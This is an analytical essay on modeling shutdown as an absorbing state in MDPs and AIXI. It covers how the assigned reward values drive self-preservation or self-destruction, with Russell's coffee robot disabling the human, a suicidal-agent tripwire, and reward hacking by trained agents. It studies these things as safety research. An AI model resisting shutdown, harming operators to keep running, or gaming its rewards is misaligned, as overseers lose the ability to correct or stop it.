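# Modeling shutdown as an absorbing state in decision-theoretic analyses of AI

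## How shutdown is written into a decision model

In decision theory and reinforcement learning, an agent is anything that chooses actions to maximize some quantity, usually reward or utility. AI safety researchers use models of such agents to study whether an advanced AI system would let people turn it off. Most of them represent shutdown in much the same way, as a single state that the agent enters and never leaves, with a set reward for being there. A state that the agent cannot leave is called an absorbing state.

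Much of the argument in these analyses depends on the value the modeler assigns to shutdown, because a maximizing agent compares that value with the values of its other options.

### The argument in words

The claim that AI systems would resist shutdown is older than most of the formal models. In *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain "drives", tendencies that are present unless something explicitly counteracts them, and he counted self-protection among them. His usual example is a chess-playing robot. A robot that is off or destroyed plays no more chess, so its own value system assigns very low utility to any action that allows this, and the robot will act to prevent it (Omohundro 2009, *AGI-08 Talk*). *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro 2013) adds that if the robot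 expects the roboticist to keep trying to unplug it, stopping the roboticist for good becomes a subgoal, because nothing in the chess utility function counts against murder. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro 2016) reduces the argument to a single conditional about chess.

The logic is indeed easy to follow. What is easy to miss is where "very low" comes from. The robot's utility function counts wins against good players. An unplugged robot adds nothing to the count, and nothing is also the least that any future can add, since a count of wins never goes down. So "off" sits at the bottom of the scale before anyone has said a word about survival. (A utility function that also subtracted for losses would not guarantee this; the sign of the other rewards matters a great deal.)

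Bostrom (2012) gave the idea a more careful philosophical form in *The Superintelligent Will*. His instrumental convergence thesis holds that some intermediate goals would help an agent achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. His first example is self-preservation. If an agent's final goal extends some way into the future, and there are many scenarios in which the agent could raise the chance of achieving it by still being around, then the agent would care instrumentally "to some degree" about its own survival, even if it placed no value on survival for its own sake.

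Bostrom also points out that software can copy itself, so an agent whose copies share its goals need not care much about preserving any one implementation. Turning off one machine does not produce an absorbing state with respect to the goal if another machine keeps pursuing it. The model fits only if shutdown ends the agent's influence over whatever it values.

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) points out a gap in the informal argument. An agent may have several goals, one of which could be respect for human preferences, and staying on may serve one goal and damage another. Getting from "self-preservation helps with goal G" to "an agent that values G will probably preserve itself" therefore requires further premises about what else the agent values and how much. This seems right, and it applies directly to the formal models. An agent that cares about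 people's wishes assigns some value to being off when people want it off, so a model that simply sets that value to zero assumes that the agent doesn't care about those wishes.

### Russell's coffee robot

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, gave a mathematical version of the argument in September 2019, in the comments under a Facebook post by the machine-learning researcher Yann LeCun. Parlons Futur's *The fascinating Facebook debate between Yann LeCun, Stuart Russel and Yoshua Bengio* reprints the exchange. Russell described a toy Markov decision process (MDP), a model of choice over time made of states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards. The agent's only reward comes from fetching coffee. A "human" in the model has some probability, however small, of switching the agent off, and the agent has a button that switches off the human. Russell wrote that the optimal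 solution includes pressing the button, even though the design includes no hatred or survival instinct.

Suppose the coffee is worth 1, everything else (including being off) is worth 0, and the human will switch the robot off on the way with probability p. Going straight for the coffee then has an expected value of 1 − p. Pressing the button first guarantees the coffee, so it has an expected value of 1 and is the better choice whenever p is above zero.

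The robot prefers to press the button at any chance of shutdown, however small, only if pressing doesn't reduce the coffee's value. Suppose that pressing takes one time step and that each step of delay multiplies the coffee's value by 0.9. Pressing first is then worth 0.9, so a robot with less than a one-in-ten chance of being shut down does better to ignore the human and go straight for the coffee. The result also depends on assigning the off state a value of 0. If the off state were worth 1, the robot would get 1 either way and would have no reason to press the button.

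The neuroscientist Tony Zador questioned in the thread whether killing people is optimal, since it invites retaliation. Russell answered that it is optimal in the MDP as he had defined it. LeCun replied that the robot has no reason to protect itself once the coffee has arrived, and that only very foolish designers would leave safeguard terms out of the objective. Both objections change Russell's model rather than identify an error in his calculation. Zador changes the transition probabilities, while LeCun changes when the task ends and what the rewards are. The toy MDP cannot settle whether real systems resemble Russell's model or one of the amended ones.

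### The parts of a Markov decision process

An MDP runs in discrete time steps. At each step, the agent is in some *state* and selects an *action* available there; one step later, it receives a numerical *reward* and enters a new state (Rose-Hulman, *The Reinforcement Learning Problem*, 2020). The transition probabilities, which give the chance of each possible next state, depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones.

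A *policy* is a rule that picks an action in every state. The *return* is the total reward from some step onward, and in tasks that may go on forever it usually includes a *discount factor*, a number γ between 0 and 1 by which each further step of delay multiplies a reward:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

The value of a state under a policy is the agent's expected return from starting in that state and following the policy. An *optimal policy* has the highest possible expected return from every state. When theorists write that an agent "would" avoid shutdown, they usually mean that avoiding it is part of an optimal policy.

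Some tasks come in *episodes*, separate runs with a beginning and an end, such as games of chess. The return for an episode is a finite sum that stops at a final step T, while a task without an end needs an infinite sum. To cover both with one formula, Sutton and Barto's standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), treats the end of an episode as entry into an absorbing state that leads only to itself and gives zero reward forever. An episode with rewards 1, 1, 1 then has the return 1 + 1 + 1 + 0 + 0 + …, which is still 3. A set of study notes on the book, also titled *Reinforcement Learning*, expresses the convention recursively, with the return at each step equal to the next reward plus γ times the return after it, and the return at the final step equal to zero.

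Modelers give the absorbing state a reward of zero because only zero makes the infinite sum of rewards equal the finite one. This choice requires no view on whether ending is good or bad for the agent. But once the agent's actions affect when the episode ends, that zero is compared with the return from continuing, and it starts to influence what the agent does.

An absorbing state can also have a nonzero reward. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) define a terminal state as one in which every action leads back to the same state with certainty. This definition restricts only transitions, so the state has a reward like any other, and the agent collects it at every step after entering.

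An agent's activity can stop in several ways, and the terms for them are easy to confuse. *Termination* is a real end of the episode, after which the agent can earn no reward. In a *time-out*, or truncation, the experimenter cuts off a task that would otherwise continue. An *interruption* is a temporary override or halt after which the agent may resume.

### A robot that works or shuts down

Take a robot with two actions. At each step it can work, for a per-step reward r, or it can shut down, in which case it receives d at that step and at every later one. Let γ be 0.9. Working forever is worth

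$$r(1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + \dots) = \frac{r}{1-0.9} = 10r,$$

and by the same sum shutting down at once is worth 10d. With r = 1 and d = 0 the comparison is 10 against 0, and the robot keeps working.

Two terms describe the sides of this comparison. The *shutdown value* is the total value that the modeler assigns to entering the shutdown state, here 10d. The *continuation value* is the expected total reward from staying on and acting as well as possible, here 10r so long as work pays at least as well as shutdown. It might seem that the robot could gain by mixing the two, working for a while and shutting down later. It cannot. Working for k steps and then shutting down is worth

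$$(1 - 0.9^k)\,10r + 0.9^k\,10d,$$

a weighted average of the two pure plans, which never exceeds the better of them.

The robot could receive a single reward D on shutting down and zero from then on, rather than d at every step. The value of shutdown is then D, and with r = 1, D must exceed 10 before shutting down is optimal. If D is 5, five times the reward for a step of work, the robot keeps working. The table shows how much this choice of reward matters when r = 1.

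| What shutdown pays | Shutdown value | Value of working forever | Optimal choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 10 | Work |
| 2 at every step | 20 | 10 | Shut down |
| 2 once, then zero | 2 | 10 | Work |
| 12 once, then zero | 12 | 10 | Shut down |

In the second and third rows, the same reward of 2 leads to opposite behavior. Describing the shutdown state as having "a reward of 2" is therefore incomplete without specifying how often the agent receives it. If the robot receives d at every step, it chooses shutdown whenever d is greater than r, regardless of the discount factor γ. If it receives a single reward D, then D must exceed r/(1 − γ), which grows as the robot gives more weight to the distant future. For r = 1, this threshold is 2 when γ is 0.5, 10 when γ is 0.9 and 100 when γ is 0.99.

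Now suppose someone else is about to shut the robot down, and the robot can prevent this by giving up an amount of reward c. Preventing the shutdown is optimal if c is less than the continuation value minus the shutdown value. With r = 1 and d = 0, the robot would give up any amount below 10, the value of all its future reward. With r = 1 and d = 0.9, the difference shrinks to 1, so the robot would not resist if doing so required giving up more than that.

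### Separate modeling choices

In the example, the episode ends permanently, at a moment the robot chooses. A modeler can change that without changing the rewards. If the operator halts the robot for three steps without reward and then lets it resume, the robot loses 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71, compared with 10 for a permanent shutdown at d = 0. The robot still has an incentive to resist, but it is about a quarter as large.

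The modeler separately chooses how much value to assign to shutdown. If this is less or more than the value of continuing, the gap may be called the *difference in value*. The chess robot and the coffee robot both avoid shutdown because it is worth less to them than continuing. Thorstad sets out a theorem by Elliott Thornley about agents that can raise or lower the chance that someone presses their shutdown button. Under six conditions on the agent's preferences and planning, an agent that prefers what it expects with the button unpressed will reliably prevent the button from being pressed, and an agent with the opposite preference will reliably press it itself.

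The number of alternatives also affects how often shutdown is optimal. The working robot has one job, so shutdown has one alternative. Suppose instead that the robot has nine jobs, each of which it could do forever, and that the rewards for the jobs and for shutdown are all unknown. We can model this by drawing the ten per-step rewards independently from the same continuous distribution. Shutdown is then no worse on average than any given job, but it is the best option only one time in ten. This is the *difference in options*: shutdown leads to one state while continuing leads to many, and the best of many draws tends to beat a single draw. Turner and colleagues prove far more general results of this kind.

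The difference in value and the difference in options are distinct sources of shutdown avoidance, and either can be present without the other. A difference in value can arise with only one alternative to shutdown, if the reward for being off is low enough. A difference in options can lead to avoidance even when that reward is not low, but this is a claim about a range of possible reward functions. Once the rewards are known, the robot just compares the value of its best alternative with the value of shutdown. The two sources therefore need different remedies. Raising d, the reward for being off, to 1 makes a robot with a single job at r = 1 indifferent between working and shutting down. If a second job that pays 1.2 is then added, the continuation value rises to 12 while the shutdown value stays at 10, so the robot again has a reason to stay on.

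## Shutdown fixed at zero and the sign of the other rewards

Omohundro's chess robot resists unplugging because its utility function counts only wins. Suppose instead that it gets 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, and that being off is worth 0. If it wins 40% of its games, draws 10% and loses 50%, its expected reward is −0.1 per game. With a discount factor of 0.9 per game, playing forever is worth −1, so the robot does better switched off.

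If the scoring changes to 2 for a win, 1 for a draw and 0 for a loss, the robot expects 0.9 per game, playing forever is worth 9, and the robot again resists being unplugged. Both scoring rules put the possible results of a game in the same order, with the same gaps between them. They differ only in where the off state falls on the scale, and few people writing a chess program would think of that as a decision about shutdown.

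### Adding a constant to the rewards

The general version takes only a little algebra. Start with any discounted Markov decision process and add a constant c to the reward at every step in every state, including the shutdown state. Every policy's return then rises by

$$c + \gamma c + \gamma^2 c + \dots = \frac{c}{1-\gamma},$$

which is 10 when c = 1 and γ = 0.9. Since every policy gains the same amount, the best policy stays the best. *Relative Value Learning* (2026) contains a proof of an equivalent lemma: adding (1 − γ)c to every reward raises the value of every state by exactly c and leaves the differences between actions as they were.

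Suppose instead that the modeler adds c only while the agent is running and leaves the shutdown state at zero. An agent that runs for T steps and then shuts down gains

$$c\,(1 + \gamma + \dots + \gamma^{T-1}) = c\,\frac{1-\gamma^T}{1-\gamma}.$$

This amount depends on T. With c = 1 and γ = 0.9, it is 1 for a single step, about 4.1 for five steps, 6.5 for ten, 8.8 for twenty and 10 for a run that never ends. A positive c therefore adds a bonus for longer runs, and a negative c adds a penalty of the same size. If every run lasted equally long whatever the agent did, all policies would receive the same bonus, and it would again make no difference. The bonus matters only when the agent can affect how long it runs, which is the situation shutdown models describe.

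Subtracting 1 from every reward, including the shutdown reward, does not change the agent's choices. Adding 1 to the running rewards alone therefore leads to the same behavior as leaving them unchanged and giving a reward of −1 per step in the shutdown state, which lowers the value of shutdown by 10.

Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, reach the same conclusion by studying reward shaping, the practice of adding extra rewards to help an agent learn faster. In potential-based shaping, the designer assigns each state s a potential Φ(s) and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. This provably leaves the optimal policy unchanged, provided that terminal states have zero potential. A constant bonus c corresponds to giving every state the potential c/(γ − 1), which is −10 in the running example.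 But the terminal state's potential must be 0, so the step into it earns a bonus of 0 − (−10) = 10 rather than 1.

A neutral version of the bonus therefore gives 1 on each ordinary step and 10 on the last one. The discounted total is 10 no matter when the run ends, because the final bonus makes up for the later ones the agent misses. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026), a paper on navigation agents, includes a proof that gives the same two amounts in general form. Raising the potential by c changes the shaping reward by −c(1 − γ) on an ordinary step and by −c on a terminal one. Müller and Kudenko note that earlier work by Sun and colleagues on constant reward shifts left out the condition on terminal states. Without it, a shift meant only to speed up learning can change which policy is optimal.

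Sometimes nobody chooses the constant at all. When a program learns a reward-like function from people's preferences between stretches of behavior, adding a constant to the function may fit the data exactly as well. As *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) points out, the learned constant is then arbitrary, yet it can decide whether ending the task is desirable. One remedy in that paper is to extend each finished run with steps from the absorbing state back to itself, all with a reward of zero, so that the learned numbers have a fixed point of reference. (Trained agents do end episodes early or drag them out for reasons of this kind, as *DERAIL* (2020) and *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) both describe.)

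### The robot with a bad job

The working robot received r = 1 per step, and the off state gave d = 0. Suppose r is −1 instead, perhaps because the work wears out parts that the designer wants to protect. Working forever is now worth −10 and shutting down is worth 0, so the robot shuts down at the first step. If someone had locked the off switch, the robot would give up any amount of reward below 10 to reach it. Its incentive to shut down is as strong as the earlier robot's incentive to prevent shutdown.

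Next, suppose the reward in the off state is −2 per step. Shutdown is then worth −20, and the robot goes back to work, even though the job gives it only negative rewards.

| Reward per step of work | Reward per step of being off | Value of working forever | Shutdown value | Optimal choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 0 | Work |
| −1 | 0 | −10 | 0 | Shut down |
| −1 | −2 | −10 | −20 | Work |

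The last row is the first with 2 subtracted from every reward, so the two rows describe the same decision problem. The middle row differs from the first only in the reward for work. A single penalty of −2, followed by zeros, would make shutdown worth −2, which is still higher than −10.

Real tasks usually mix signs. Designers often charge a small cost per step so that the agent hurries, and pay a reward when it finishes. Suppose that a delivery takes ten steps at −1 each, and that on the eleventh step the robot receives B and the episode ends. The whole job is worth

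$$-6.5 + 0.9^{10}B \approx -6.5 + 0.35B,$$

which is positive only if B is more than about 18.7. With B = 15, the robot does better to switch itself off at the start than to make the delivery. If it somehow got halfway, though, only five costly steps would remain, and finishing would be worth about 4.8. The same robot, with the same rewards, would then resist being turned off. So the sign that matters is that of the continuation value relative to the shutdown value. The sign of the per-step reward settles the question only when every reward on the way has the same sign.

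### AIXI and probabilities that fall short of one

In all these examples, the modeler explicitly set shutdown's value to zero. In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) found a case in which the zero is present without anyone specifying it. They studied AIXI, Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal learning agent.

AIXI works in cycles, taking an action and then receiving a percept, which consists of an observation and a reward. It assumes only that some computer program, possibly with an element of chance, generates the percepts. It treats every such program as a hypothesis, gives shorter programs more weight, and adjusts the weights as percepts come in. It takes the action with the highest expected discounted reward across the weighted collection. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) illustrates the weighting with a universal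 computer whose program tape is filled by coin flips, so that a particular program of n bits comes up with probability 2⁻ⁿ. No real machine could carry out the calculation, but researchers use AIXI to study what extremely capable agents would do in principle.

Some programs stop producing output, either because they halt or because they loop forever without delivering the next percept. No algorithm can find and remove all of these programs, so AIXI has to keep them. Such a program might give one possible next percept a probability of 0.6 and the only other one 0.3, leaving 0.1 unassigned. A *semimeasure* is a rule for assigning probabilities in which the probabilities of the possible continuations may sum to less than one.

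Martin and colleagues interpret the shortfall, 0.1 in this example, as the agent's probability of dying at that step, meaning that it receives no more percepts and takes no more actions. This interpretation fits the formal framework, where a policy is a function from histories to actions and each history has to end in a percept. If the percept never comes, the function has no input and the agent can't act again. The definition is also very general, since for any sequence of death probabilities, there is a semimeasure that represents it.

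The other way to model death is as an absorbing state. Theorem 5 connects the two models. It starts with an environment whose probabilities sum to less than one and builds a second environment by adding a "death percept". The percept's probability at each step equals the shortfall, its reward is 0, and once it appears it repeats forever. The probabilities in the second environment therefore sum to one. The theorem shows that every policy has the same value in both environments, because each term the death percept adds to the expected return is multiplied by its reward, which is zero.

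So an agent that plans with a semimeasure behaves as if it could enter a shutdown state with reward 0, even though its description includes no such state or reward.

Suppose an agent receives 1 per step with γ = 0.9 and has a one-in-ten chance at each step that the next percept never arrives. Its value V satisfies V = 0.9(1 + 0.9V), which gives about 4.7, compared with 10 in a safe environment. If the reward is −1 instead, the value is about −4.7, compared with −10. In both cases the risk moves the value more than halfway to zero, which leaves the agent worse off when the reward is positive and better off when it is negative.

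Theorems 7 and 8 describe the behavior of AIμ, a version of the agent that already knows the true environment. Any lethal action, meaning one that leads to certain death, is worth 0. By Theorem 7, if rewards are bounded and non-negative, AIμ never takes a lethal action, provided that some available action has a nonzero value, since otherwise all its options would tie. By Theorem 8, if rewards are bounded and negative, every action that lets the agent live on is worth less than 0, so AIμ takes a lethal action whenever one is available.

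Martin and colleagues summarize the second result as applying to rewards between −1 and 0, but their proof requires rewards strictly below zero, because an agent that could collect 0 forever would be indifferent between doing so and dying. Both theorems cover only certain, immediate death. With smaller risks, the agent has to weigh the danger against the action's other effects.

### Why the usual invariance does not apply

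In Theorem 8, moving the rewards from the range 0 to 1 down to the range −1 to 0 turns an agent that avoids death into one that seeks it. This can look like a mistake, because in ordinary decision theory a utility scale has no natural zero. Multiplying all utilities by a positive number and adding a constant gives a new scale for the same preferences, much as temperature can be measured in Celsius or Fahrenheit.

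Adding a constant to the rewards preserves the agent's choices when the constant applies to every outcome. Death in a semimeasure has no explicit reward to add a constant to, so its implicit reward stays at 0 while every other reward drops by 1. This is in effect the partial shift derived earlier, with c = −1, so it penalizes long life. If the modeler adds the death state explicitly and lowers its reward to −1 along with the others, the agent's choices are the same as before the shift. Multiplying the rewards by a constant doesn't cause this problem, because zero times any number is zero.

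The invariance therefore still holds. The two reward ranges encode different preferences about death, though the modeler may not have meant to encode any. Martin and colleagues treat the choice of reward range as a setting for how strongly a universal agent tries to preserve itself. This seems right, though the range plays that role only because they use semimeasures. In a model with an explicit shutdown state, the setting is instead the difference between the rewards for running and the reward for being off, both of which the modeler can see.

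### What a survivor learns about danger

AIXI has to estimate from experience how dangerous its environment is, whereas AIμ is given this information. AIXI's experience is skewed because it never observes its own death.

Suppose that each step carries a 10% chance of death, and that the agent initially gives equal probability to this environment and a safe twin, which keeps the percepts' relative probabilities but scales them up to sum to one. Each time the agent survives, the odds in favor of the dangerous environment are multiplied by 0.9, because survival was certain in the twin and only 90% likely in the dangerous environment. After twenty steps the odds are about 0.12 to 1, so the agent gives the dangerous environment a probability of about 11%. Its estimate of the chance of dying on the next step has fallen from 5% to roughly 1%, although the true chance is still 10%.

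Theorem 10 generalizes this. The ratio of AIXI's belief in a risky environment to its belief in the safe twin never rises, and it falls whenever the agent survives a step that carried some risk. Only the agent's death could raise the ratio, and the agent can't learn anything after that. Theorem 11 adds that AIXI's estimated chance of death goes to zero in the limit, on the sequence of actions it actually takes. The proof depends on how AIXI weights short programs, so it doesn't extend automatically to similar agents with other priors. The limit also applies only to an agent that survives, and at a constant 10% risk of death per step, only about one agent in eight survives twenty steps.

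Suppose an agent has two actions, one always safe and the other, jumping off a cliff, always fatal. With non-negative rewards, AIXI never jumps. Without a jump, this environment produces exactly the same percepts as one in which jumping is safe, so the agent gets no evidence against the danger. It could get that evidence only by jumping and surviving. The agent becomes certain that it will survive on its current course, but it may go on believing that a jump would kill it.

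A learning agent can therefore badly misjudge its own risk of shutdown even when its reasoning is sound. An agent that has survived many risky steps by luck will give up less to prevent the next one than AIμ would. If rewards are negative and the agent tries a method that causes shutdown half the time but survives, it becomes more inclined to believe that the method doesn't work, and may look for another.

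### Self-destruction as a tripwire

Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest using the agent in Theorem 8 as a tripwire, a mechanism that shuts a system down when it shows signs of dangerous capability. The designer normally has to specify the condition that triggers a tripwire, and a sufficiently intelligent system may find a way around any condition that people can write down. Their alternative needs no explicit condition because the agent receives negative rewards, which make ending its own existence the best thing it can do. While it is too weak to do this, it tries to keep its losses small. Once it becomes competent enough to destroy itself, it does so instead of continuing to improve itself toward superintelligence.

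Self-destruction is attractive as a safety measure because a more capable agent reaches it sooner, whereas a conventional tripwire becomes easier for the agent to get around.

Such an agent is dangerous because its rewards don't penalize harm done on the way to termination. It takes whichever route loses it the least reward, which could involve wrecking the facility it runs in or provoking people into destroying it. Martin and colleagues concede that a suicidal agent would itself be a safety risk and that giving it a relatively safe way to destroy itself is a significant design challenge.

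Shutting down to escape negative rewards works only if shutdown fixes the agent's reward at 0 from then on. If the operators are likely to repair the agent and put it back to work at −1 per step, shutdown avoids little of that negative reward, and the agent may do better to make repair impossible. Omohundro's robot, by contrast, had a reason to stop the roboticist from unplugging it. Designers could instead choose the shutdown value so that the agent has no strong reason to avoid shutdown or to cause it.

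AIμ is also far from anything that people could build. Martin and colleagues caution that it would be naive to expect all agents to behave like these incomputable ones. I read the tripwire as an illustration of how the sign of the rewards can affect an agent's behavior, rather than as a design.

### The shortfall read as ignorance

Nine years later, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) questioned the interpretation of the shortfall as a chance of death, on which all of this depends. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, they argue that it is just as natural to treat the shortfall as ignorance. When a program in AIXI's collection stops producing output, the only certainty is that one hypothesis has stopped making predictions. They know of no strong argument that this tends to coincide with the agent's death.

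A program may halt after a history in which nothing threatens the agent. Conversely, a program could represent the destruction of the agent's hardware by continuing forever with blank observations, in which case there would be no shortfall. *Golden Handcuffs* takes up another reading, in which the probability that the universal machine stops is a measure of novelty, or of the risk that what the agent has learned no longer applies.

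If the missing 0.1 stands for ignorance, the agent no longer has a single probability distribution. It has a set of them, one for each way of handing out the missing tenth. In the earlier example, the first percept's probability lies anywhere from 0.6 to 0.7 and the second's from 0.3 to 0.4, with the two summing to one. The technical term is a *credal set*, which *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) defines as a closed and convex set of probability distributions. (Convex means that any weighted average of two members is also a member.)

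An agent with a credal set needs a rule for valuing its options, and Wyeth and Hutter examine the Choquet integral. For a payoff f and a semimeasure ν, it is

$$\int_0^\infty \nu(f \ge b)\,db + \int_{-\infty}^0 \left[\nu(f \ge b) - \nu(\Omega)\right] db,$$

where Ω is the set of all infinite histories and ν(Ω) = 1. The first part goes up through the payoff levels b and adds up, at each level, the probability that ν guarantees to payoffs at least that high. The second part does the corresponding subtraction for levels below zero.

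Let the first percept lead to a payoff of 10 and the second to a payoff of 2. The payoff is certain to be at least 2 and has a guaranteed probability of 0.6 under ν of reaching 10, so the Choquet integral is 2 + 0.6 × 8 = 6.8. Giving the missing tenth to the worse percept produces the same value, 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 2. In general, for the semimeasures in question and bounded payoffs, the Choquet integral equals the lowest expected payoff over the whole credal set, so an agent that maximizes it plans for the worst case. On the death reading, the missing tenth earns 0, and the value is 6.6.

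How much difference this makes depends on the rewards. Wyeth and Hutter prove that if there are finitely many possible rewards, all non-negative and one of them 0, the Choquet integral of the discounted return equals AIXI's standard value. The worst continuation of a history that breaks off is then a reward of 0 forever, which is also what the agent receives in the death state. An agent with rewards from 0 to 1 therefore behaves the same under both readings, and Theorem 7 still describes its choices, though it may no longer be right to call them "avoiding death".

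With other rewards, the readings can recommend different actions. Wyeth and Hutter give the example of a "perilous" environment with two actions. Action 1 gives a reward of 1 and is safe, while action 2 gives a reward of 2 but has a 50% chance of ending the sequence before the reward arrives. The discount weights are ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on. On the death reading, always taking action 1 is worth 1 and always taking action 2 is worth ⅔, so the agent chooses action 1. They note that the Choquet integral for action 2 is higher, because 0 isn't among the possible rewards. It is 4/3, since the worst continuation after the sequence ends is now a reward of 1 forever, so the agent chooses action 2 instead.

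Subtracting 3 from both rewards brings out the difference between the readings.

| Rewards for actions 1 and 2 | Reading of the shortfall | Always action 1 | Always action 2 | Better action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Death, worth 0 | 1 | 0.67 | 1 |
| 1 and 2 | Ignorance, worst case | 1 | 1.33 | 2 |
| −2 and −1 | Death, worth 0 | −2 | −0.33 | 2 |
| −2 and −1 | Ignorance, worst case | −2 | −1.67 | 2 |

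On the death reading, the shift changes which action is better. On the ignorance reading, it lowers both actions' values by 3 and preserves their ranking, as adding a constant to the rewards usually does. This is because every distribution in the credal set sums to one, so the constant applies to every possible history, including the worst one.

Theorem 8 no longer holds under this reading. If all rewards are negative and an action leads to a certain shortfall, the worst-case agent values that action as though the lowest possible reward would follow forever. It therefore has no reason to seek the shortfall, and the proposed tripwire would not work. The models with an explicit shutdown state are unaffected, because they state the value of being off as an assumption that doesn't depend on how missing probability is interpreted.

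Wyeth and Hutter also extend AIXI to utility functions that need not be sums of rewards. Anyone who keeps the death reading in this setting has to assign a utility to every history that breaks off, so the value of ending becomes an open choice. An advantage of the ignorance reading is that, under suitable conditions, a computer can approximate the Choquet value through ever better lower bounds. This is not generally possible for the standard value when some rewards are negative.

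Wyeth and Hutter describe their analysis as exploratory and leave the main philosophical question open. Reading the shortfall as ignorance does not by itself justify assuming the worst. An agent that assumed the best would value a guaranteed shortfall as highly as the best possible future and would seek one out, whatever the sign of its rewards. Another option is Solomonoff's normalization, which roughly ignores the programs that have stopped predicting and scales up the remaining probabilities until they sum to one. This leaves no shortfall to interpret, and adding a constant to every reward does not change the agent's choices. Wyeth and Hutter suggest looking for a philosophically justified version of this normalization, but they don't claim to have found one.

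## Trained agents that end episodes early or prolong them

People who train agents have accidentally produced some that do better switched off. Irpan (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet*, describes a coworker who was teaching an agent to navigate a room. The episode ended without penalty if the agent walked out of bounds. Negative rewards were plentiful and positive ones were too hard to reach, so the agent learned to leave quickly for a total of 0 instead of staying for a long episode of likely losses. Martin and colleagues derived the same choice for an ideal agent with negative rewards.

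Irpan says the story is second-hand and that he hasn't seen a video of the behavior, though he finds it plausible. He doesn't mention a fix. The obvious one is a penalty for leaving, but it would have to be larger than the expected losses from staying.

### The wolf that ran into rocks

A similar case, a game in which AI wolves hunt sheep, became famous on the Chinese internet. ChinAI's *The AI Wolf Refuses to Play the Game*, which introduces a translated news article and reports remarks by one of the game's designers, lists the rewards. A wolf gained 10 for catching a sheep and lost 1 for running into a rock, which ended its life. It also lost 0.1 for each second it went without catching a sheep. During the first 20,000 training iterations, the designers saw the wolves get worse at catching sheep because they had learned to run into a rock instead.

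Ten seconds of chasing without a catch carried the same penalty as hitting the rock, so a wolf that expected to chase for longer than that and catch nothing did better to crash at once. Catching a sheep after t seconds is worth 10 − 0.1t, which is more than the −1 for crashing if t is below 110. Suppose that a chase lasts 30 seconds, succeeds with probability p, and ends the game either way. Its expected value is 10p − 3, so the wolf should chase whenever p is above one in five.

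Crashing was therefore the better choice only for wolves that were bad at hunting. This fits the designer's own explanation, which was that the training had been too short. With more iterations the wolves did learn to catch sheep. Some commentators blamed the reward scheme instead, and they had a point as well, since a heavier penalty for the rock would have kept the early wolves chasing. (Many more saw their own burnout in the wolf.)

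In the models of the earlier sections, the continuation value assumes that an agent that keeps running will act as well as possible. A learner in the middle of training, like the wolf, can only estimate that value from the results of its present behavior, which may be much worse. It can therefore learn to end episodes in a task where an optimal policy never would. Once it ends them quickly, it gets little of the practice that might make continuing more rewarding than ending.

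In the boat race described in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), the agent prolonged the episode instead of ending it early. The designers wanted it to finish the race, but as Irpan explains, the game also gave points for collecting power-ups, and collecting them repeatedly was worth more than finishing. He contrasts this with a reward of 1 for finishing within a set time and 0 otherwise, which would remove the incentive to delay but is often too rare for agents to learn from. All three cases predate the current generation of AI systems and are useful mainly because the incentives are so easy to see.

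### Learned rewards that are always positive or always negative

In these examples, someone wrote the rewards and could have checked their signs. *Adversarial imitation learning*, which trains an agent to copy an expert's demonstrations, instead gets its rewards from a network called the discriminator. Given a state and an action, the discriminator estimates the probability D that they came from the expert rather than the agent. The agent's reward increases with D.

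Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* that researchers were using several formulas to turn the discriminator's output, D, into a reward, and that the choice of formula determined in advance whether the agent would have an incentive to prolong episodes or cut them short. With every formula, the end of an episode implicitly had a reward of 0.

| Reward formula | Possible signs | Reward when D = 0.5 | Built-in tendency |
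|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D) | Never negative | 0.69 | Prolong the episode |
| log D | Never positive | −0.69 | End the episode |
| log D − log(1 − D) | Either | 0 | Depends on D |

At every step, the first formula gives a positive reward and the second a negative one, regardless of how well the agent imitates the expert. The third can give either, but an untrained agent is easy to tell from an expert, so D is low and the rewards are mostly negative. As a result, agents commonly learn early in training to end episodes sooner instead of imitating the expert.

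Kostrikov and colleagues use a tiny MDP to show that the first formula can make an agent prefer a detour to the expert's own route. There are two ordinary states and a goal. The expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. The agent goes from 1 to 2, back to 1, to 2 again, and only then to the goal. A fully trained discriminator that compares the two routes gives D = 1/2 for the step from 1 to 2, 2/3 for the step to the goal, and 0 for the step back, which the expert never takes. With natural logarithms, the rewards are about 0.69, 1.10 and 0. At γ = 0.99 the expert's route is worth

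$$0.69 + 0.99 \times 1.10 \approx 1.78,$$

and the detour is worth

$$0.69 + 0 + 0.99^2 \times 0.69 + 0.99^3 \times 1.10 \approx 2.44.$$

Repeating the first step adds 0.68, while delaying the goal by two steps subtracts only about 0.02. With these rewards, the expert's route is better only if γ is below roughly 0.73, far lower than the values people normally use. The discriminator would keep adjusting as the agent changed, so the calculation describes only one moment in training, not the final result.

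Kostrikov and colleagues also ran an experiment with no learned reward. In Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot has to hop forward, and the episode ends if it falls. They froze an untrained discriminator that output 0.5 for every input, so the agent received the same reward of 0.69 at each step whatever it did. The agent never saw a demonstration, yet it scored around 1000, about a third of the expert's score and more than a network trained to copy the expert's actions directly. Some of that score came from Hopper's own scoring, which also rewards staying upright. Even so, a researcher who saw only the score could easily have concluded that the discriminator had learned something.

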